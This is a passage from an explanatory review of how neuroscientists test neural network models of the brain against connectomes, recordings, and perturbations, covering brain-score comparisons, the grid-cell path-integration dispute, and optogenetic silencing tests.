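The 100 unknown gains affect the activity only through one number, K. If K is 0.5, S is 2, and if K is 0.75, S is 4, so the wiring alone doesn't determine the activity. But if a recording shows that a neuron with m = 3 has an activity of 6, then S must be 2, and the activity of the other 99 neurons follows from their m's. One recording would also be enough for a network of 10,000 neurons with one shared signal, while a network with two independent signals would need two. Without the connectome, the m's would be unknown, and a recording from one neuron would reveal nothing about the rest.

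The recording determines K but not the gains. K could be 0.5 because every neuron contributes a little feedback or because one neuron contributes all of it. A student can therefore reproduce the activity of every neuron while relying on the wrong neurons to sustain it. Silencing neurons one at a time would distinguish these possibilities, because silencing a neuron that supplies all the feedback would reduce S from 2 to 1.

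Beiran and Litwin-Kumar also use their theory to estimate which neurons are most worth recording, and they applied it to teacher networks built from two fly connectomes, one for movement in larvae and one for the adult's sense of direction. These results are encouraging for connectome-constrained networks, as are Lappalainen and colleagues' simulations with sparse wiring. But Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's student networks had a perfect connectome, and the set-up doesn't include the errors that modellers make about real cells. An animal doing many things will probably also have higher-dimensional activity than one doing a single task, and so require more recordings.

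Mi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Connectome-constrained latent variable models of whole-brain neural activity*, tried something similar with a real animal, the worm *C. elegans*. Their model represents the worm's nervous system as 300 neurons, about 170 of which experimenters had recorded while the worms were exposed to chemicals. Mi and colleagues hid some of the recorded neurons during training and then predicted their activity. Models limited to the worm's real connections predicted this activity significantly better than models that could connect any neurons, although the sign and strength of each connection still had to be learned in training.

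Mi and colleagues compared nine versions, including one that learned its own sparse connections, so sparsity alone probably doesn't explain the benefit. But they didn't include a scrambled connectome, so the study can't show how well a false wiring diagram of the same kind would have done.

### Adding activity to cortical anatomy

Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, used data on both the anatomy and the activity of the same neurons in a mouse's visual cortex. They trained networks of 312 units on three simple decision tasks. In some networks, they penalized connections according to the neurons' real positions and wiring. In some, they based the starting weights on correlations between the neurons' recorded activity. The table gives the average accuracy over 20 runs. On the second and third tasks, 0.50 is no better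 than guessing.

| Network | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.625 | about 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| Anatomical penalty | 0.628 | 0.812 | 0.939 |
| Anatomical penalty, starting weights from activity | 0.917 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| The same, with those weights shuffled | 0.950 | 0.866 | 0.951 |

Shakiba and colleagues conclude that anatomy shaped the networks' dynamics without uniquely determining them, and that information about activity was the decisive constraint. This agrees with Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's conclusion, but the evidence here is weaker. Anatomy was included only as a penalty, so training could still change the connections, and the networks' dynamics would not have been fully determined even if a real connectome does fully determine them. The researchers also measured success at the tasks and did not compare any unit with the neuron it represented.

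The shuffled weights worked as well as the originals, so the activity data did not help by showing how particular pairs of neurons interact. The overall distribution of the weights doesn't fully explain the benefit either, because performance fell when Shakiba and colleagues redrew the values at random from that distribution. The results clearly show that networks can perform about equally well but be organised differently. With a different version of the anatomical penalty, accuracy was similar, but the networks were much less strongly divided into groups of closely connected units.

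### Constraints that break symmetries

We can also choose between equivalent settings by adding facts about what neurons can do and how much energy their activity uses. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that surprisingly few such facts are needed. They describe three *symmetries*, which are changes to a network's neurons that leave its computation the same. The first rescales a neuron's activity and compensates in the outgoing weight, as in the gain example. The second swaps the roles of two neurons. The third mixes, or *rotates*, the information that several neurons carry.

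A limit on energy breaks the scaling symmetry. In the example at the start of this section, g times v had to be 6. If training also penalises g² + v², the penalty is smallest when both equal √6, or about 2.45. Differences between neurons, such as their positions or the transmitters they release, prevent them from swapping roles freely. A connectome has much the same effect, because two neurons with different connections are not interchangeable.

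Suppose two neurons have to represent two independent quantities, x and y, each equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. One neuron could carry x and the other y, or they could carry a rotated version, (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. Later neurons can easily recover x and y from these mixtures. If activity could be negative, both schemes would use the same energy, measured as the average squared activity.

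Real firing rates can't be negative, so each neuron needs a baseline that keeps its activity at or above zero. For the separate neurons, a baseline of 1 is enough, and the total energy is 2 × (1/3 + 1) = 2.67. The mixtures can fall as low as −√2, so they need a baseline of √2, and the total is 2 × (1/3 + 2) = 4.67. Mixing now takes 75% more energy. A network trained to save energy should therefore give each neuron one quantity, which is also the arrangement researchers find easiest to interpret.

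Whittington and Dorrell stress that the result depends on the task. If x and y are never large at the same time, so that their sizes always add up to 1 or less, the mixtures need a baseline of only 0.71 and use less energy. So modellers need to know what an animal experiences as well as what its neurons can do.

Energy limits may determine which method a network uses to solve a problem. Whittington and Dorrell discuss a task in which a network can classify four points either with two neurons that use a simple dividing line or with four neurons that each recognise one point. Which method takes less energy depends on how far apart the two classes are, and the activity of individual neurons shows which one the network has adopted.

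Adding a constraint that breaks a symmetry produces a single answer, but that answer matches the organism's only if the organism has the same constraint. The penalty on g² + v² selects 2.45 whatever the real neuron does. Not all ambiguities are symmetries of this kind. The model neurons in Lappalainen and colleagues' fly networks never send negative signals, and their connections and signs are fixed, but the models still disagreed about T4c. Whittington and Dorrell call their thesis "a long way from substantiated", particularly for vision, where researchers often don't know exactly what the brain is computing.

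### Recovering the terms of an equation

The other kind of biologically informed neural network, which learns the terms of a differential equation, has its own version of the problem. Crossley, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable mechanistic operator recovery with biologically-informed neural networks*, tested when such networks find the right terms. They generated artificial data from equations like the one for cells filling a scratch, with an added term V for drift:

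∂u/∂t = ∂/∂x (D ∂u/∂x − uV) + uG

Separate networks again learn the density u, the spreading term D and the growth term G, and another learns V. Training minimises

error on the data + w × violation of the equation

(plus a small penalty at the edges), and the modeller chooses w.

In one test, the true spreading term was D = 3u². With w = 0.0001, the network for u fitted the data closely, but the learned D was badly wrong. Violating the equation counted less than a thousandth as much as the error on the data, so training did almost nothing to correct D. With w = 1,000, the equation counted for so much that the network fitted the data poorly, and D was wrong again. Values of roughly 0.1 to 1 worked best.

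With w = 0.0001, the model predicts well even though its mechanism is false. Crossley and colleagues detect this by discarding the network for u, putting the learned terms into the equation, and solving it forward from the starting density. If D is wrong, the solution usually diverges from the data. The test works because the network for u can fit the data without the equation, much as PINNet's fully connected route can bypass its pathways. With that network gone, the prediction has to come from the proposed mechanism alone.

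A model can pass this check and still have learned terms that are wrong at some densities. In another test, D was constant and the densities in the data were all between about 0.4 and 0.6. The learned D was close to the truth within that range and unreliable outside it, but the forward solution was accurate because the densities never left the range. Five times as many measurements made the learned D more accurate within the range but left it uncertain elsewhere. An experimenter would have to start with a more crowded dish to find out how the cells spread when they are crowded.

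## When different architectures predict the same brain recordings

Crossley and colleagues exposed wrong terms by removing the flexible network that had masked them. By contrast, researchers who compare neural networks with the mammalian brain usually add a fitted layer between the network and the recordings, and that layer can mask large differences in architecture.

Most of this work concerns the ventral visual stream, the chain of cortical areas that lets people and monkeys recognise objects. Signals enter at V1 and pass through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT).

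### The fitted map

Researchers show the same images to an animal and to a network. They then predict each recorded neuron's response from a weighted sum of the units in one layer of the network, as Cao and Yamins do, and choose the weights (b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on) to minimise

Σ (measured response − predicted response)² + λ(b₁² + b₂² + b₃² + …)

The first sum covers the images used for fitting, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured responses to new images. Researchers usually report the median over neurons and use the network's best layer for each brain area.

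The map is very flexible. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) compressed each layer into 6,862 random mixtures of its units and fitted them to about 2,400 images at a time, so each neuron had nearly three times as many adjustable weights as images. The penalty and the new images guard against memorising, but the map can still recombine whatever features the network contains.

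Suppose a neuron's response is 3x + y, where x and y are two properties of an image. Network A has one unit for x and one for y, so weights of 3 and 1 predict the neuron perfectly. Network B has units for x + y and x − y, and weights of 2 and 1 work just as well, because 2(x + y) + (x − y) = 3x + y. A third network with units for x, y and a thousand properties that don't affect the neuron could also predict it perfectly, with weights of zero on the extra units. Accurate prediction therefore shows that a network contains the information needed to predict the neurons, in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but not that the network computes x and y as the brain does.

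A common alternative, centred kernel alignment (CKA), fits no weights. With X as a table of the network's activity (a row for each image and a column for each unit) and Y as the same table for the brain,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

after subtracting each column's average. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA also gives networks A and B a perfect match, but it is sensitive to how strongly each property is represented. If x and y vary independently and by equal amounts, a network with units for 10x and y scores only 0.71 against network A, while regression could not tell the two apart. A related method, representational similarity analysis, checks whether the pairs of images that produce similar activity in the network also do so in the brain.

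### Networks modelled on the visual cortex

CORnet-S is a convolutional network with four blocks, which its designers meant to correspond to V1, V2, V4 and IT (*Could simplified stimuli change how the brain performs visual search tasks?*). It is also recurrent, meaning that signals can pass through the same block several times before moving on. Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues introduced it in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) and argued that it follows the brain's anatomy more closely than standard networks do. It was among the top models on Brain-Score, a public benchmark that combines several comparisons with neurons and behaviour. It also reproduced some of the timing of IT activity, including how long it takes before the object in a given image can be identified from that activity.

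*Beyond accuracy* (2020) reports that CORnet-S's developers tested hundreds of architectures on Brain-Score while developing the model. Part of its high score may therefore be due to luck in the search, much as one of 50 wrong pathway databases can match a measurement by chance. But Kubilius and colleagues report that models with high Brain-Scores tend to score well on other data too, so luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

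*Beyond accuracy* tested whether CORnet-S, which had one of the best neural scores available, makes mistakes on the same images as people. This measure had not been used in designing the network. It counts only agreement beyond chance, because two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of images by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Despite its high neural score, CORnet-S made errors more like those of ResNet-50, a standard network without recurrence, than like those of people.

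VOneNets have biology built into their first stage only. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes how this stage imitates V1 with a bank of Gabor filters, each of which responds to stripes of a particular angle and width in a small part of the image. The designers drew the filters' angles, widths and sizes at random from distributions measured in real V1 neurons. Half of the 512 channels imitate simple cells, which respond only if the stripes are in exactly the right position, and half imitate complex cells, which tolerate small shifts. The first stage also adds noise like that of real neurons. Training leaves the filters fixed and sets the weights of the ordinary convolutional network that follows them.

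### Near-ties in V2, V4 and IT

Han and colleagues used Brain-Score to compare 15 networks with recordings from macaques. Eleven of the networks were convolutional, including three VOneNets. The other four were transformers, which have no sliding filters and let every patch of an image exchange information with every other patch. Nobody designed transformers to resemble the visual cortex.

The architectures made almost no difference to the scores in three of the four areas. The standard deviation was 0.021 in V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in IT, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation. Leaderboards rank networks by differences of about this size.

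The three VOneNets scored significantly higher than the other models on the V1 recordings. This is a success for built-in biology, because their designers took the filters from published measurements of V1 and did not fit them to these recordings. The result mainly confirms a description of V1 that biologists already had. The comparison lacked a control with unrealistic filters, such as a Gabor bank with the wrong range of stripe widths, so we can't tell which of the measured properties produced the advantage.

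The near-ties elsewhere might occur because the architectures are equally good models of the cortex, or because the scores don't distinguish good models from bad ones. Recordings from a brain can't settle this, because nobody knows the cortex's true architecture.

### Replacing the brain with a known network

Han and colleagues therefore replaced the brain with an artificial network, the target. They recorded 3,000 units from each of its layers and scored six candidate networks against those recordings, as they would with recordings from a monkey's brain. The candidates were AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 (convolutional), CORnet-S, a transformer, and an MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. One candidate always had the target's architecture and was trained on the same photographs from different starting weights, except for the Mixer, whose weights were identical to its target's.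 A reliable method should give that candidate the highest score.

The test was much easier than the real problem. The activity contained no noise, the correct architecture was always among the candidates, and recordings from an animal cover a far smaller share of its neurons. Even so, regression identified the wrong architecture for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, though it was right for most layers. In many other layers, the correct architecture's lead over at least one rival was not statistically significant.

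The most troubling mistake was to match layers of ResNet18 with CORnet-S, a recurrent network. A researcher who trusted the scores would have concluded that the target had recurrent connections, when it had none. Passing a signal through one block three times is the same calculation as passing it through three successive blocks if those blocks have identical weights. The layers of ResNet18 have different weights, so this equivalence does not excuse the mistake. Neuroscientists have used the same kind of evidence, the higher scores of recurrent networks, to argue for recurrence in the visual cortex.

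To measure how well a score separates the right architecture from the wrong ones, Han and colleagues define an *identifiability index*:

index = (score of the right architecture − average score of the wrong ones) / (score of the right architecture + average score of the wrong ones)

If the right architecture scores 0.80 and the others average 0.60, the index is 0.20/1.40, or 0.14. If the others average 0.78, it falls to 0.01, and an index of zero means that the right architecture's score equals the others' average. The index can miss an error like the one with ResNet18 because it averages the scores of the wrong architectures. If the right architecture still scores 0.80, but one wrong architecture scores 0.82 and the other four score 0.60, the index is 0.11 even though a wrong architecture scores highest.

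The index was higher for deeper layers and for realistic images. Images of texture and noise, which Brain-Score uses for V1 and V2, were the worst at separating the architectures. Han and colleagues had only 135 of these images, compared with at least 3,000 of every other kind, which may explain part of the difference.

CKA did better than regression and gave the right architecture the highest score for every target, though some wrong ones scored nearly as high. When Han and colleagues recorded all the units in each layer instead of 3,000, the gap between the right and wrong architectures widened. More complete recordings of real brains might therefore help distinguish architectures.

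The problem is harder with real brains, because no candidate model will ever have exactly the right architecture. Biologists want to know about broad features, such as whether the cortex does something like convolution or attention. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three target networks, excluding each target's exact architecture from the candidates. Scores varied so much within each group that the two groups overlapped in most layers. With regression, the difference was not significant for three layers of the convolutional network VGG13, six of ResNet34 (also convolutional) and one of a transformer. With CKA, the numbers were one, seven and seven. A researcher who tested only one network of each type could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

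AlexNet also predicted the monkey recordings about as well as it predicted another copy of AlexNet. Nobody thinks the monkey's cortex is an AlexNet, so this suggests that even a correct architecture could not score much higher. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, a high score is almost as probable under a false architecture as under the true one.

### Architecture before and after training

Larger comparisons in people gave similar results. Conwell and colleagues (2021), in *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models*, compared 72 networks with brain scans (functional MRI) from 16 regions of the human visual system. Even removing convolution, as transformers and Mixers do, had very little effect on how well the networks predicted brain activity. The training task had clear effects. Networks trained to sort images into categories, or to learn from images without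 labels, did relatively well. Reweighting the networks' features to fit the brain data also improved predictions substantially, and the fitted weights worked equally well for thousands of new images.

If reweighting a network's features improves its match to brain recordings even on new images, part of that match comes from the fitted map, so the score describes the network and the map together. This is not overfitting in the usual sense. The title of a study by Storrs and colleagues (2021), *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting*, includes both training and fitting as conditions.

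Different architectures share failures as well as successes in matching brain recordings. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, used representational similarity to compare 14 convolutional networks with human brain scans, without fitting a map from network activity to brain activity. The networks could fully capture the brain's representation of real objects at early stages of visual processing but not at later ones, and they did not fully capture its representation of artificial objects at any stage. Changing the architecture or training, or adding recurrence, made little difference.

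If training can bring such different architectures to nearly the same score, the effect of architecture is better studied before training. ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* reports on work by Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025), who compared dozens of wide, untrained networks with random weights to recordings from monkeys and people. Convolutional networks whose dimensionality changed in particular ways from layer to layer came close to the scores of classic trained networks.

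This result and that of Conwell and colleagues are compatible. Convolution may give a network a head start towards features that predict the cortex, and other architectures may catch up after training on enough images. Convolution could then be a useful inductive bias even though a trained network's good score is no evidence that the cortex performs convolution. The head start doesn't show this either, because nearby parts of natural images tend to be related, and any system that exploits this, however it works, would resemble a convolutional network in some respects. A wide random network also has many features, and a map fitted to brain data can select the useful ones.

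How closely untrained networks match trained ones depends on the brain area and on the comparison. Leutengger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Match Backpropagation at V1*, tested four learning rules in the same convolutional architecture against brain scans of three people viewing 720 images. In V1, untrained networks matched those trained with backpropagation. In human areas that respond selectively to faces, bodies and places, however, *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* found that a trained ResNet-50 predicted responses much more accurately than the same network with random weights. V1 mostly detects simple local patterns, so it is not surprising that training matters less there.

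*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* used an evolutionary search to find architectures that match the brain without training. With random weights, these networks matched the brain better than trained classifiers did, by both regression and representational similarity. But the search used brain data to choose the architecture, so it was itself a kind of training. The result shows that architecture can have a large effect on the score, not that the brain has the chosen architecture. Other architectures might match equally well, just as Prinz and colleagues found that model lobster circuits with different synapses could produce similar activity.

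### Grid cells and networks that track position

In grid cell research, the argument from prediction starts from a task instead of wiring. *Grid cells* are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region that sends signals to the hippocampus. Each one fires at many places as an animal moves around, and these places form a regular triangular lattice. The cells are grouped into a handful of *modules*. Cells in the same module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, but shifted relative to each other. The spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next.

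Neuroscientists widely believe that grid cells help with *path integration*, or tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. Several teams trained recurrent networks to do this and reported that some units developed grid-like firing. If training a network only to track its position produces grid cells, then path integration would seem to explain why brains have them.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, make the most detailed case. Their network receives the speed and direction of a simulated animal in a square enclosure and has to output the activity of simulated *place cells*, hippocampal neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. When the researchers made each simulated place cell active over a broad area, the network developed square lattices. When they also suppressed each cell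 in a ring around that area, called a *surround*, the lattices became irregular. Adding a rule that the network's own units could not have negative activity produced regular hexagonal lattices like those in the brain.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested how often grid cells appear across more than 11,000 networks. They varied the architecture, training method and output format, mostly using settings close to those that had worked before. Most networks learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed grid-like units, even though they counted a network as a possible success if just one unit had a high enough grid score.

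Whether a network developed grids depended on the form of its output. Networks trained to output coordinates, or the activity of place cells without a surround, did not develop grids. Nearly all the networks that did were trained to output one particular profile with a surround, called a *difference of softmaxes*. To produce this profile, the designers rescale a narrow bump and a wide bump across the place cells, then subtract the wide one from the narrow one.

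A simplified example in one dimension shows why the surround matters. One place cell has activity exp(−d²/2), a plain bump, where d is the distance from the cell's centre in bump widths. Another has activity exp(−d²/2) − ½ exp(−d²/8), a bump with a surround. Each profile is a sum of waves, and the table gives the strength of four of these waves in each profile.

| Distance between peaks of the wave | Plain bump | Bump with surround |
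|---|---|---|
| Infinite (the same everywhere) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 12.6 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 6.5 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 4.2 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

Learning to produce a target favours the waves that are strongest in it. In the plain bump, the strongest "wave" doesn't repeat, but in the bump with a surround it repeats every 6.5 widths. The target therefore contains a preferred spacing before the network learns anything about movement. If the bump is 12 centimetres wide, that spacing is 78 centimetres, and doubling the width doubles the spacing. Schaeffer and colleagues found this kind of dependence in their networks. The width the programmer chose for the target determined the grid's spacing, so the spacing was not a prediction about the brain. Almost all the networks also learned only one module.

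The grids were fragile as well. Schaeffer and colleagues trained 1,086 networks with a more general form of surround, in the range where theory predicted grids. One had higher grid scores than the networks trained on the difference of softmaxes, but two others with the same settings and different random seeds did poorly. Grids also disappeared when the simulated place cells were made more realistic, with fields of different sizes and often several per cell, although these networks tracked position just as accurately.

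### The reply and what followed

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that grid cells "robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should", and are absent when it predicts they should be. This defence is serious because their team had published a mathematical theory of the conditions in 2019, so thousands of failures outside those conditions would not count against the theory.

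Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that the theory concerns the training target, not path integration. The theory also applies to simple networks that receive no information about movement and so can't path-integrate. Sorscher and colleagues had themselves obtained hexagonal grids from such a network, so path integration can't be what produces them.

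The two teams also disputed how sensitive the grids are to the width of the target. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the reply showed grids for widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, while their own tests covered 8 to 20. The networks in the reply had 4,096 units instead of 1,024, so Schaeffer and colleagues repeated their tests at the larger size and found the grids still highly sensitive to width. The other team had also released code in which a more complicated network, with 50% dropout, produced square lattices from plain bumps. The lattices vanished when Schaeffer and colleagues reduced the dropout, although the network tracked position as well as before.

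Both teams accept that the surround is essential, so whether real place cells have one is the more important question. The theory assumes that every place cell has a carefully tuned surround and that the population represents all parts of the enclosure in the same way. In *Testing assumptions underlying a unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, Schaeffer and other colleagues (2023) judged both assumptions biologically unlikely. Place cells are known to be more common near borders, landmarks and rewards, for example, which conflicts with the second assumption.

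Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review the whole dispute. They have their own theory of grid cells, so they are not neutral, but they partly agree with each side. They don't consider the need for fine-tuning a fatal objection, because the brain could use the right settings. They take the objection about the shape of place cell responses more seriously, because plain bumps fit real place cells better than bumps with surrounds do.

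They also argue that path integration matters more than Schaeffer and colleagues' answer suggests. Without it, the special target still produces hexagonal lattices, but their orientations fall into two groups 30 degrees apart, a split that experimenters don't see in real modules. When a network also has to track movement, the lattices share one orientation. Lattices that are shifted copies of one another make tracking easy, because the active cell and the latest step together determine which cell should fire next. Path integration therefore seems to explain why the lattices in a module align, even if the target explains why they are hexagonal.

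Getting several modules took a further choice. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several modules emerge without the designers building them in, and both use a training objective that penalises two places for having similar activity by

exp(−D²/2σ²)

where D is the difference between the network's activity in the two places, and σ sets how much difference is enough. Raising D from σ to 2σ lowers this penalty from 0.61 to 0.14, while raising it from 3σ to 4σ lowers it by only 0.01. The network gains little by separating places that are already distinct, so it concentrates on those it still confuses, and a combination of several modules does this well. One of the two models is by Dorrell, Whittington and colleagues and the other by Schaeffer and colleagues, so the critics also think that some version of path integration, with the right additional constraints, can explain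 grid cells. But modellers found those constraints when they already knew what grid cells look like. A network that reproduces the lattice is much weaker evidence than it would have been in 2004, before anyone had seen one.

Dorrell and Whittington also describe standard recurrent networks that have a good module of grid cells but don't appear to use them to track position. A separate population of units, which fire in parallel bands across the enclosure, seems to do the tracking, and the networks can path-integrate without their grid cells. In the leading account of the brain, grid cells are an essential part of the mechanism, and measured connections between entorhinal neurons support that account. This finding is worse for the argument from prediction than anything in the original exchange, because the networks have the right task, accurate output and units that look like real neurons,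 and they still seem to work differently from the brain.

### Newer comparisons

Schaeffer and colleagues describe an earlier study in which networks trained on place cells with surrounds predicted recordings from a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. That nearly meets Cao and Yamins's standard for a mechanistic model. But in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, networks of this type developed few grid cells and only one module.

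They suspect that the scores depend on how many independent patterns a network offers to the fitted map. They measure this with the *participation ratio*,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃² + …)

where the λ's are the variances of the network's activity along independent directions. Four directions with equal variance give a ratio of 4, while variances of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give only 1.6. Networks with higher ratios predicted the mouse recordings better. Schaeffer and colleagues warned that this correlation was not yet strong evidence, but other groups have since found similar ones for monkey vision and human hearing. If the explanation is right, one network could outscore another because it gives the regression more material, and not because it works more like a brain.

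In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) compared hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training images. The dimensions most similar to human brain activity were the ones that all kinds of networks learn. Reducing each network to fewer than 10 of these shared dimensions had little effect on its representational similarity to the brain. This would explain why such different architectures get nearly the same score. What matches the brain in a network is mostly what doesn't depend on its design, so the match is very little evidence about whether the design is right.

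Fewer than 10 dimensions may be enough partly because measures of overall similarity give most weight to whatever varies most. The 2026 paper *Representation Biases* warns that variance is a poor guide to importance, because networks represent some features more strongly than others for reasons such as complexity or frequency in the training data. In the earlier example, the network with units for 10x and y may rely on y as much as on x, but CKA would depend almost entirely on x. A model could therefore match the brain's strongest signals and miss weaker ones that are essential to the mechanism.

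A harder test of a fitted map is to try it on kinds of images that were absent from the fit. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* (2024) does this for 38 models. A map that works only because some combination of features happens to suit photographs of objects is less likely to predict responses to very different images.

Han and colleagues suggest designing images for which two architectures predict different responses, instead of averaging over thousands for which they agree. For example, an interaction between two widely separated parts of an image can't affect a unit in an early layer of a network with only local connections, but it can in a densely connected network. An experimenter could show a monkey each part alone and then both together, and check whether a neuron's response to the pair differs from the sum of its responses to the parts.

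## Testing a model by disturbing its parts

An image can distinguish two models only if they respond to it differently. Some mechanisms produce the same activity as each other for every image, so researchers have to interfere with the circuit itself to tell them apart. In a perturbation test, they also disturb the matching part of the model in the same way, without retraining it, and compare the results. Gupta and colleagues' comparison with protein knockdowns was a perturbation test, but the ablations of the fly model were not, because nobody removed anything from a real fly.

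A small example from Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, shows what a disturbance can add. Two brain areas, A and B, are always either both active or both silent. In a *feedforward* circuit, an outside input activates A with probability p₀, and A always activates B. In a *recurrent* circuit, each area has its own outside input, which arrives with probability p₁, and each area always activates the other. Both areas then stay silent only if both inputs are missing, so the two circuits look the same when

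(1 − p₁)² = 1 − p₀

If p₀ is 0.5, this makes p₁ about 0.29. However often we record whether the areas are active, we can't tell from the records which circuit produced them. But if an experimenter forces B to stay silent, A is still active half the time in the feedforward circuit and only about 29% of the time in the recurrent one, because B no longer helps activate it.

### Two circuits with nearly identical activity

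Sourmpis and colleagues then built larger versions of both circuits, with 250 simulated neurons in each area. They adjusted the connections until each neuron in the feedforward circuit had almost the same average activity as its counterpart in the recurrent one. Both circuits responded to a stimulus about half the time. They called a response a *hit* and defined it by the activity of area A alone, so that silencing area B would not automatically change the number of hits.

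Next they treated the two circuits as if they were unknown brains. They recorded 2,000 trials from each, fitted networks to half of them and kept the other half for testing. Each unit in a fitted network stood for one recorded neuron. One kind of network was generic, with smooth units that could connect to any other unit with either sign. The other kind had four constraints:

- Each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them, a rule known as *Dale's law*.
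- Inhibitory neurons connect only within their own area.
- Neurons send brief all-or-nothing spikes.
- Training penalises connections between areas, to keep them sparse.

Neither network contained any information about whether B connects back to A.

The disturbance imitated *optogenetics*, a technique in which experimenters make chosen types of neurons sensitive to light and control them with a laser. Sourmpis and colleagues silenced area B by stimulating its inhibitory neurons, which suppress their neighbours, and activated it by stimulating its excitatory neurons. They scored the networks with a *trial-matching loss*, which pairs each simulated trial with a recorded one so that the total difference in activity is as small as possible. A lower loss means that the simulated activity is closer to the recorded activity.

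| Network | Feedforward, undisturbed | Feedforward, disturbed | Recurrent, undisturbed | Recurrent, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.16 | 1.15 | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| All four constraints | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Without Dale's law | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 2.21 |
| Without local inhibition | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 1.19 |
| Without spikes | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Without the sparsity penalty | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

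On undisturbed trials the generic network did slightly better than the constrained one, so anyone choosing between the two by held-out accuracy would have picked it. But when the researchers silenced area B, every trial in the generic network became a hit, although silencing B changed the hit rate by only about 3 percentage points in the recurrent circuit and not at all in the feedforward circuit. Averaged over both circuits and both kinds of disturbance, the predicted change in hit rate was off by 48.5 points for the generic network and 7 for the constrained one.

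A good fit can hide such a mistake. Suppose an excitatory cell and an inhibitory cell in B both fire at a rate of 2 in every undisturbed trial. In the brain, only the excitatory cell connects to A, with a strength of 1, so A receives 2. A generic network could connect only the "inhibitory" unit to A, with a strength of +1, and A would still receive 2. If a laser then drives the inhibitory cell to 10, which silences the excitatory one, A receives nothing in the brain but 10 in the model.

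### Which constraints helped

This example also explains why Dale's law and local inhibition made the most difference overall when constraints were removed one at a time. The light first drives cells of a known type, and these two rules ensure that those cells have the right kind of effect on the right neighbours. Recordings of undisturbed activity contain little information about these effects.

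Adding spikes did not clearly help, though they are as biologically real as Dale's law. The version without spikes did slightly better on the feedforward circuit and worse on the recurrent one, and the overall difference was not significant (p = 0.31). Sourmpis and colleagues suggest that spikes may matter more for disturbances with precise timing. The sparsity penalty did not help on the recurrent circuit. It seemed to help a great deal on the feedforward circuit, which has no connections from B to A for a network to find, but even that benefit is doubtful because the 95% interval around the loss of 1.37 is plus or minus 1.42. Biological realism therefore improved results on this test only when it captured the particular facts that determine how a disturbance spreads.

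Many of the individual figures are uncertain because each version had only three to six training runs. The constrained network's overall advantage is clear, though, with an average loss under disturbance of 0.26, against 1.19 for the generic network (p = 0.0003). But the comparison favoured the constrained network, because the reference circuits themselves had spiking neurons, fixed signs and local inhibition, so its constraints were certain to be true of them.

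The hit rate was also a poor guide to whether a network had the right connections between the areas. An average error of 7 points is larger than the 3-point difference between the two circuits when B is silent, so a network could score well with the wrong connections. Stimulating B's excitatory cells is a finer test, because it makes activity in A rise early only if B connects directly back to A. The constrained networks reproduced this difference, and all four constraints, including spikes and sparsity, seemed to help. But Sourmpis and colleagues judged this by eye and expect it to be less reproducible than their main result.

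### The same test in mice

The fairer test used real mice, whose brains might not match the model's assumptions. The mice had learned to lick a spout for water after a whisker was touched and, one second later, a sound played. Sourmpis and colleagues used existing recordings from 18 mice to build networks of 1,500 neurons, 250 from each of six areas of the cortex. No single session had recorded all these neurons, so they combined data from many sessions. They also trained each network to produce the mouse's jaw movements.

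In separate sessions, experimenters had silenced one area at a time during the touch, the delay or the licking, and had recorded only whether the mouse licked. The networks did not train on these sessions. The generic network again fitted undisturbed trials better, with a loss of 0.62 against 0.76 for the constrained network. But the constrained network better predicted how silencing would change the probability of licking, with an average error of 16 percentage points against 21 (p = 0.014). Dale's law and local inhibition again accounted for most of the improvement.

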